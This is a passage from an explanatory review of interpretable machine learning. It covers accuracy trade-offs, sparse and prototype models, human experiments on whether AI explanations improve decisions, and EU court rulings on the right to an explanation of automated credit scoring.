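Some lending specialists have reached a similar view. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes interpretable models that "appear to break" the trade-off, and says black boxes are probably no more accurate on the tabular data that lenders mostly use. But it cites Rudin for this, so its support isn't fully independent.

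### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin has a theory of why simple models often match the accuracy of complex ones. It concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every possible model whose accuracy on a given dataset is within, say, one percentage point of the best anyone has achieved. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model.

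She suspects that these sets are often large, because quite different algorithms tend to reach about the same accuracy on the same data. Much of her argument depends on the word "probably", since a large set could in principle consist entirely of complicated models.

The argument is stronger when the outcome is noisy, meaning that it partly depends on things no model could know. A borrower with perfect finances may lose her job a month after taking out the loan. Suppose a model correctly identifies the underlying pattern in a share a of cases, and the real outcome goes against the pattern with probability q. The model's prediction then comes true in this share of cases:

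measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + a(1 − 2q)

Any difference between two models in a therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. The two-switch problem from the section on proofs is about the worst case for simple models, since a scorecard can get at most three of its four combinations right. Even there, noise brings the models together:

| Chance that the outcome goes against the pattern | Perfect model | Best scorecard | Gap |
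|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 40% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Predicting crime is a very noisy problem, which may be why three rules, COMPAS and a random forest all reach about 66% accuracy. Recognizing a cat in a photograph involves almost no noise, so a model that misses part of the pattern loses all the accuracy that part would have added.

The remaining gap in accuracy can matter despite the noise. A bank that handles 40,000 applications would make 2,000 more mistakes with a model that was 5 percentage points less accurate. Equally accurate models can also treat the same person differently. Two models with 66% accuracy would disagree about 68% of people if each was wrong about a different 34%. *The Attribution Impossibility* treated having many good models as a problem for explanations, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity, because experts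 can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But someone at the bank makes that choice, and it could decide whether a particular applicant gets her loan.

### Comparisons across many tables of data

To find out how often a simple model is good enough, researchers test many methods on many datasets, since individual successes like CORELS can't show this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables of data. When the task was to predict a quantity, such as a price, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression usually ranked highest. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that can also include a few pairs of interacting variables. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. For these tasks, one could predict the ranking from characteristics of the dataset. The paper contrasts this with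 classification, the task of choosing between categories such as "repays" and "defaults".

All 16 methods are interpretable, so this ranking helps a bank choose among them but doesn't show how much accuracy the bank would lose by excluding black boxes. Methods that explicitly search for the smallest model, such as CORELS, took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The extra time probably matters little to a bank that trains a model a few times a year.

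*XNNTab* (2025) compares both kinds of model. It describes a neural network for tabular data that uses sparse autoencoders, the tool Anthropic applied to language models. On two datasets, the network did as well as every standard black box in the comparison, including XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On another, it did slightly worse than XGBoost and random forests.

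The same results also count partly against Rudin's position. XNNTab beat the older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, and a plain linear model tied with it on only one. So the traditional simple models did lose some accuracy on most of these datasets. XNNTab recovers most of that accuracy, but people then have to trust that its learned features mean what their labels suggest, and that was the weak point of sparse autoencoders in language models.

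### Pretrained models for tables

A newer kind of black box may have widened the accuracy gap again. Researchers train networks such as TabICL in advance on a great many tables. The bank then gives the network its past loans along with the new application, and the network makes a prediction without further training, much as a chatbot answers a question about a pasted document.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make this kind of model readable. They kept TabICL's network but replaced its last stage with a weighted average of past outcomes:

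score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Each y is 1 if that past borrower repaid and 0 if not, and the weights add up to 1. Borrowers who resemble the applicant get larger weights. In the simplest version only the nearest ones count, so if the model looks at ten borrowers with equal weights and seven of them repaid, the score is 0.7. These are the average results on 55 datasets, each with two possible outcomes:

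| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| TabICL, several predictions combined | 83.33% |
| TabICL, single prediction | 83.05% |
| TabICL's network with an ordinary last stage, retrained in the same way | 82.91% |
| Weighted average, three versions | 82.79% to 82.88% |

Miftachov and colleagues compare their versions with the third row and call the loss of accuracy from interpretability negligible, since the gap is at most 0.12 points. That is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the new last stage. But a bank would compare them with the best model it could otherwise use, which is in the first row and is about half a point more accurate. On 40,000 applications, that gap means about 200 more wrong decisions, which is not negligible, though the bank might accept it to get a readable model.

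A person can follow only the last step of this model, and everything before it is a black box. The bank can see which past borrowers counted and how much, and a loan officer could look up their files. But the network calculates 512 numbers for each person and uses them to measure who is similar. If it treats two people as similar because of their postcodes, the list of weights won't show it. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) has a similar goal, using linear models that apply near a given case. These resemble LIME's scorecard, but they are meant to make the prediction, not just imitate it.

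All the models in the table above share TabICL's network, so their scores don't show how much worse an ordinary scorecard or an explainable boosting machine would do. Pretrained models may once again be more accurate than the simple models that Rudin defends, even if the readable versions of those pretrained models score almost as well as the originals.

Some tabular data is also much harder to model than a bank's. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that models people can follow can't solve many interesting real problems. Genetic data can have thousands of input variables, and disease may depend on combinations of them. The paper cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is hard to dispute when the black box really is better. But the paper also notes that flexible models tend to learn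 accidental patterns when there are many variables, so someone has to show that the black box's advantage holds up with new patients.

### Images

A pixel means nothing on its own, unlike an input variable such as "prior offences" in the tables above. A rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark, predict a sparrow" would fail if the bird moved its head. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

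Her group's solution was a network that explains itself the way a birdwatcher might. During training, it picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble its prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A user can see that the network chose "clay-coloured sparrow" because the bird's head and throat resembled the prototypes for that species. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they aren't a post-hoc explanation.

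Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. But a deep network still computes the similarity between two heads, and its output doesn't show whether that similarity is based on their stripes, their colour or the lighting. A person can therefore follow only the final addition. Nobody has a model for photographs that is readable all the way from the pixels to the answer and competitive with a deep network, and prototype networks are far from being one.

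### Language models with most of their weights removed

In an ordinary language model, nearly every unit in a layer affects every unit in the next, so a circuit for even a simple task can involve a great many connections. To make a more readable model, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained language models with most of the weights forced to be exactly zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so there are far fewer paths to trace.

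They then took a set of simple tasks and, for each one, removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. In the sparse models these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits were also necessary, since switching off only the few units in a circuit made the model much worse at the task. This is a stronger result than most circuit research can offer, because a network may contain a second circuit that does the same job (see the section on proofs).

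The comparison holds prediction quality fixed, so the drawback of sparsity has to appear elsewhere. Most of the possible connections in a sparse model do nothing, so it presumably has to be larger than an ordinary model to predict equally well. Making an existing model sparse by removing weights would also reduce its ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, reports that such models keep "some" of their language ability, which is a weak claim for a system meant to answer questions.

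The follow-up examines single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. It also calls the zeros trivially interpretable, since a missing connection does nothing, but counting them as successes would be misleading. If 99% of a model's weights were zero and nobody understood the rest, 99% of its weights would be "interpretable" and the model would still be a black box. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

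These are research models. Pythia-70m, the ordinary model the follow-up used for comparison, has about 70 million weights, while Qwen3-32B, the open model whose neurons Cammarata studied, has roughly 450 times as many. OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, using simple conversions between their internal activity to try to link the two. If this works at scale, people could read the sparse model to understand the ordinary one. But the sparse model would then be another separate description of a black box, and someone would have to check that it was faithful.

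### What a rule against black boxes would change

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. How much this would change depends on the data. Data on loans and criminal records have a modest number of meaningful variables and a noisy outcome, and the measured gaps in accuracy are often half a point or less and sometimes zero, so the law could forbid many of the black boxes now on sale. In genetics, a hospital might well be able to show that it needed the black box. For photographs, the effect would depend on whether prototypes count as interpretable. The law would not affect large language models, since no interpretable model can yet do what they do.

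The rule would be hard to enforce, because a company that never looked for an interpretable model could truthfully say that it knew of none. CORELS can prove that no better rule list exists on the training data, but it can't prove this for every kind of interpretable model. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids the problem by requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. The applicant's bank would then have to train an additive model on its past loans and publish the accuracy of both models. The bank would have an argument for keeping the black box if it were 3 points better, but if the difference were a tenth of a point, the bank would have to justify choosing a model that doesn't show why she was refused.

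## Experiments with people who are shown explanations

A loan officer who works with a readable model can see why it refuses someone. Experiments with people can test whether this helps her make better decisions, but few researchers run them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on XAI from Scopus, a large research database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the collection, had tested a method on people.

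The true share is probably higher. The search covered phrases in which "human" or "user" is followed by a word such as "test" or "feedback", but not "study", so a paper whose abstract mentions a "user study" and none of the listed phrases counts as untested. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included user tests.

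Many of the tests they did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### How a trial works

A typical trial gives three groups the same task. The first group works alone, the second gets the AI's advice, and the third gets the advice with an explanation. The difference between the second and third groups' results shows what the explanation adds. Without the second group, researchers can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the advice.

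Researchers measure the accuracy of people's final decisions and often their overreliance, which is the share of wrong advice they accept. Some also measure how far people move away from a badly wrong prediction, as a sign that they noticed the error. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

Accuracy alone can hide a lot. In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so:

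accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice that people accept, and o is their overreliance. Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept any advice at all, so that a rises from 90% to 95% and o from 50% to 70%. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

| | AI right in half of cases | AI right in 80% of cases | AI always right |
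|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| Advice with explanation | 62.5% | 82% | 95% |

In the middle column, the trial would find no effect from the explanation, even though people were accepting far more bad advice. In the last column, the explanation looks like a success. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports on a trial that included only cases in which the advice was correct, and it acknowledges that whether people agree with wrong advice is a separate question.

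### A model people can read

Rudin wants banks and courts to use models that people can understand directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how ordinary people use such models. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about the apartment by fixed amounts and added the results. Some people saw this arithmetic and others saw a black box, and the model used either two input variables or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation could affect their answers.

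People who saw the arithmetic of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict, which is one test of understanding. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-variable black box. On typical apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its answer.

The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who saw the model as a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country.

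Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers were distracting people from the strange layout. Two later experiments fit this idea. When people had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than people shown the arithmetic in the earlier experiments. When a line of text pointed out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic almost disappeared.

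The clearest evidence of harm comes from a single invented apartment, though the effect appeared in three of the four experiments. This is a problem for a bank that expects its officers to catch errors just because they can see the scorecard. It doesn't refute Rudin, whose electrical-grid team spent far longer with its models than anyone spends on a dozen apartments.

### Explanations for wrong answers

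Several earlier trials had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these trials was much better at the task than the people were. In one trial, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with help from an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked helpful in that trial.

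Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right. The AI got 84% right, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

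People working alone got 82% of the beer reviews right. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they got 89% right, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When LIME was also used to highlight the words that had counted most, accuracy was 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the plain confidence score in any of the three tasks.

On two of the tasks, beer reviews and law questions, this flat average hid the kind of change shown in the table above. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have caught the AI making obvious mistakes and learned to discount its answers.

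No software could write usable explanations for the law questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, condensing a textbook's argument for each right answer and composing an equally polished argument for each wrong one. These explanations were plausible but unrelated to what the model computed. The law results therefore measure how people respond to a plausible argument for a wrong answer, similar to what a fluent chatbot can now write on request.

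Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second choice whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI didn't necessarily tell them the right answer.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might do better than people recruited online, since they know the subject and could recognise a bad explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right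 73.0% of the time.

They then got advice on six more patients. For three of these the advice came from an ordinary model, and for the other three it came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also got an explanation, in the form of a heat map of the X-ray. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points:

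| | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own university, reports that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though this evidence of the fault was on the screen.

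The heat maps may have helped a little with the biased models. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is compatible with no effect and with a benefit that a hospital would want, but even the top of that range is well short of the 11.3-point loss caused by the biased advice.

A bright patch over the ribs could mean that the model used bone density, or it could be a false alarm, which saliency maps produce even for a network that works properly. A clinician who has learned to expect some stray patches has little reason to reject the diagnosis because of another.

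*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a trial with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice, since the heat maps came last. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

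### Feeling informed

People can find explanations useful even when the explanations don't improve their decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people judged beer reviews with help from an AI. Of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, 57% said its help was useful, compared with 70% of those who got explanations written by an expert and adapted to the AI's confidence. The group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

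Language models can now supply such explanations cheaply. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a trial in which a language model explained the charts that XAI methods produce. Participants felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more. In the statistical analysis, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for about 94% of the rise in trust. People seem to trust a system more because they feel that they understand it, although the same participants rated both their understanding and their trust, and something else could have raised both ratings. Neither rating shows that people understood the AI better. To test that, researchers have to give people a task, such as predicting the model's next output.

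Earlier work cited by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that the mere presence of an explanation may increase trust. If so, a bank could get its loan officers to trust a system more by showing them reasons that had nothing to do with the applicant. Researchers can test for this by keeping the form of an explanation and removing its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the scores among the input variables for ten cases and showed the results to clinicians without telling them that anything was wrong. Few trials include such a control, and without it a rise in trust could be a response to the format.

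People can also perform worse with the interfaces they trust more. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment on interfaces that force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. With these interfaces, people accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the least helpful ones. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues warn of an illusion of understanding, in which a doctor follows bad advice because the explanation agrees with what she already believes.

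### When checking is easier than doing

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from a set of mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, and that they choose, more or less sensibly, whether the effort is worthwhile. In a simplified form, a person should check when

effort of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × value of getting it right

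If one piece of advice in five is wrong and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking the advice is worth at most 10 cents of effort. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier, and in many earlier experiments it didn't. For example, to check an AI's estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, people had to judge its estimate for each ingredient, which is about as much work as estimating the whole meal themselves.

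The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong one time in five. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size.

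The other experiments varied the effort and the reward. When the researchers wrote the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), people had to trace it square by square, and they accepted as much wrong advice as people who had no explanation. In an experiment with 114 people, paying people more for right answers reduced overreliance, which is evidence against the view that people are unable to resist a machine's advice.

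These are good experiments, and they show that the poor results elsewhere aren't inevitable. But they depended on a special kind of explanation, a path through a maze, which lets people check the answer for themselves. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and if it crosses one, anyone can see that the AI has made a mistake.

Most explanations in this field don't help people check the model's answer the way the maze explanations did. A loan officer can learn something about the model from a SHAP score of −0.3 for debt, but she can't use it to check whether the applicant would repay. The heat maps in the pneumonia trial had the same weakness, since a clinician couldn't learn what was wrong with the patient's lungs by looking at highlighted ribs. An explanation that quotes a bank statement is more like the maze, because the officer can open the statement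 and see whether the figure is there. If the maze results generalize, explanations that people can check will help and importance scores alone mostly won't. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this only on mazes, so their account of why other trials failed is still a reinterpretation.

### Radiologists and a language model's reasoning

A diagnosis with its reasoning written out is somewhere between a heat map and a maze, since a specialist can check at least some of the steps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group had no AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as a diagnosis alone, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step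 reasoning. For the ranked list, the table counts only the first diagnosis as the AI's answer:

| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

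Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. This is one of the better results for explanations in trials with experts. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

The last column of the table doesn't support that conclusion. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, whether or not they came with reasoning. If the reasoning had helped them catch errors, they should have followed fewer of the wrong diagnoses that included it.

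Part of the advantage may have come from the advice itself. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues restricted the comparison to cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, the step-by-step group still did better. With about 25 radiologists in each group, the trial is too small to show which analysis is more accurate.

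The result for the ranked list is worrying for a different reason. When the first of the five diagnoses was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own answer in 63% of cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct, and in 80% of cases where the explanation was wrong too. A list of five ought to encourage doctors to consider several possible diagnoses, as they are trained to do.

### Pooling the experiments

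Single trials vary so much that it helps to combine them. In a meta-analysis, researchers put the results of many experiments on a common scale. A usual choice is Hedges' g, which for human-AI teams is roughly

g = (average score of the team − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation of the scores

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two was better alone. Across more than 100 experiments, the combination did worse on average (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of its better partner's results.

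The average combines gains from adding the AI where people were better at the task with losses from adding a person where the AI was better. Presumably, people who are good at the task can tell when to ignore the AI's advice, while weaker ones overrule it when it is right.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes an attempt to keep this work up to date using AI agents, which search for new experiments, read them, extract the numbers and recalculate the average with minimal human involvement. The latest estimate is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the new estimate isn't evidence that teams have got worse. Its accuracy also depends on how well the agents read the papers, which someone would have to check by hand on a sample.

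Both averages cover people working with AI whether or not the AI gave explanations, so they don't measure what explanations add, but they do show how much room there is for a good explanation to help. When the AI performs better than the person, a useful explanation has to get people to overrule it less often overall but still overrule it when it is wrong. In most of the trials in this section, explanations did no more than get people to overrule the AI less often.

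### What a 20-minute task leaves out

Most of these experiments paid participants a few dollars for a short task. Participants in the apartment experiments earned $2.50 or less in each of the first three, and those who solved mazes got $4 for 20 minutes. A loan officer, by contrast, has training, a manager, and a reason to care whether the loan goes bad. She can also phone the applicant, which no participant could do.

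Experience could help in a way that these tasks can't detect. Someone who uses the same model for a year may learn that its explanations go wrong for self-employed people, and start to read those more carefully. She could just as easily stop reading explanations by the second week. The rule about effort suggests that she is more likely to stop if the model is good. Checking a 50-cent answer is worth 10 cents of effort if one piece of advice in five is wrong, but only half a cent if one in 100 is, so a very accurate system might get the least scrutiny. No experiment described here ran for long enough to show which happens.

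Expertise may not solve the problem either. Suh and colleagues cite work in which experts in a field were vastly overconfident about how well they understood XAI methods they had helped design. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

The medical trials did use professionals, but they used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Researchers also have to invent the bad advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes recommendations that were deliberately extreme, so that everyone would agree they were unsafe. Doctors may well find borderline advice harder to resist. That experiment also used identical explanations for safe and unsafe recommendations for the same patient, so the explanations couldn't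 help doctors tell them apart.

A bank could run a more realistic trial by giving explanations to half of its loan officers, chosen at random, and comparing how many of each group's approved loans had gone bad after two or three years. That would show whether explanations helped officers reject the model's bad approvals. It would not show whether they helped officers avoid refusing good applicants, because the bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

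## Explanations in use: surveys of firms, rejected applicants and the courts

People affected by a company's decision often don't see an explanation of it, unlike participants in trials of explanations. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug their own models. Advocates of explainable AI usually have people such as refused loan applicants in mind, but those people rarely read the explanations.

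Engineers can make good use of explanations if they read them correctly. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues planted faults, such as missing values, in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists examine it with SHAP or with charts from an additive model, then surveyed another 197. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

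These methods have since become common, at least in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024). About four in five of the firms that used AI used some explanation method, and SHAP was among the most popular. Yet 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, partly because they had bought it from someone else. A firm can run SHAP on a model it bought without knowing what data the supplier trained it on.

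Companies have their own reasons to debug their models, but less reason to explain a refusal to someone who won't become a customer. The explanation a rejected applicant receives therefore depends largely on what the law requires.

### A €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

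The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019, and the ruling became final.

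After the ruling, the company gave CK no further information. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation. She then sued the city.

According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's eventual judgment in her case, the company had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

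CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score with an equally inaccurate account of how it calculated that score, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used about CK (including her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

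This would have been close to a complete scorecard, which suggests that CK's problem was the company's secrecy rather than the complexity of the calculation. A person could have followed it if the company had shown it.

### Who decides when one company scores and another refuses

The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in February 2022, but the CJEU put them on hold that December to deal first with a German case about SCHUFA, a company that supplies credit scores.

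A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose which items it had used or how it had weighted them. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

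If that argument had worked, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed not to have decided anything, and the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The CJEU (2023) rejected the argument. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that companies base "solely" on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient.

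A company may make a decision of this kind only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid basis for its scores.

Much now depends on the words "draws strongly". A lender that treats the agency's score as one factor among many could argue that the agency's calculation isn't a decision. But having a loan officer approve each refusal might not change much. If the officer nearly always follows the score, it still largely determines who gets a loan, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many officers would follow a bad score.

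### What the company has to explain

The CJEU ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in her favour. It held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used in the decision.

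The word "actually" makes this a requirement for faithfulness, and the requirement for an intelligible form is close to NIST's Meaningful principle. The CJEU derived both requirements from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people state their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do this effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. The expert's list might therefore have given CK the formula, all her values and a year's worth of other people's scores without helping her understand why the operator had turned her down.

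The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a complicated calculation doesn't relieve a company of its duty to explain. This duty is hard to meet with a deep network, because the company itself may not know the reasons for a decision.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company can give one truthfully even if its model is a deep network, and doing so reveals little of the formula.

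A company could still try to hide discrimination in the way Goethals and colleagues described, by truthfully telling CK that she needed a higher income without telling her that a man with her income would have got the contract. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the company used, so the company couldn't leave out her sex. She might then ask what difference her sex had made.

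The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow CK to verify that the company really had decided in this way. The CJEU required the company to describe what it actually did and to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had sent her, but did not adopt the expert's method of checking. CK could compare the explanation with her own data, which she has a separate right to see, but would have to rely on a regulator or a court for most other checks.

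### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

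This arrangement is sensible because a judge can read the full formula and have an expert compare it with the explanation, while competitors learn nothing. The comparison could also expose a convincing but false explanation, which the applicant could hardly detect alone. But a dispute over €10 a month may take several years and require both a judge and an expert.

The ruling didn't settle whether CK should have had the phone contract. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, states that the court doesn't decide the dispute itself. The case therefore went back to Vienna. Even there, the dispute was about enforcing her right to an explanation, and contesting the refusal would be a further step.

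### Three European rights

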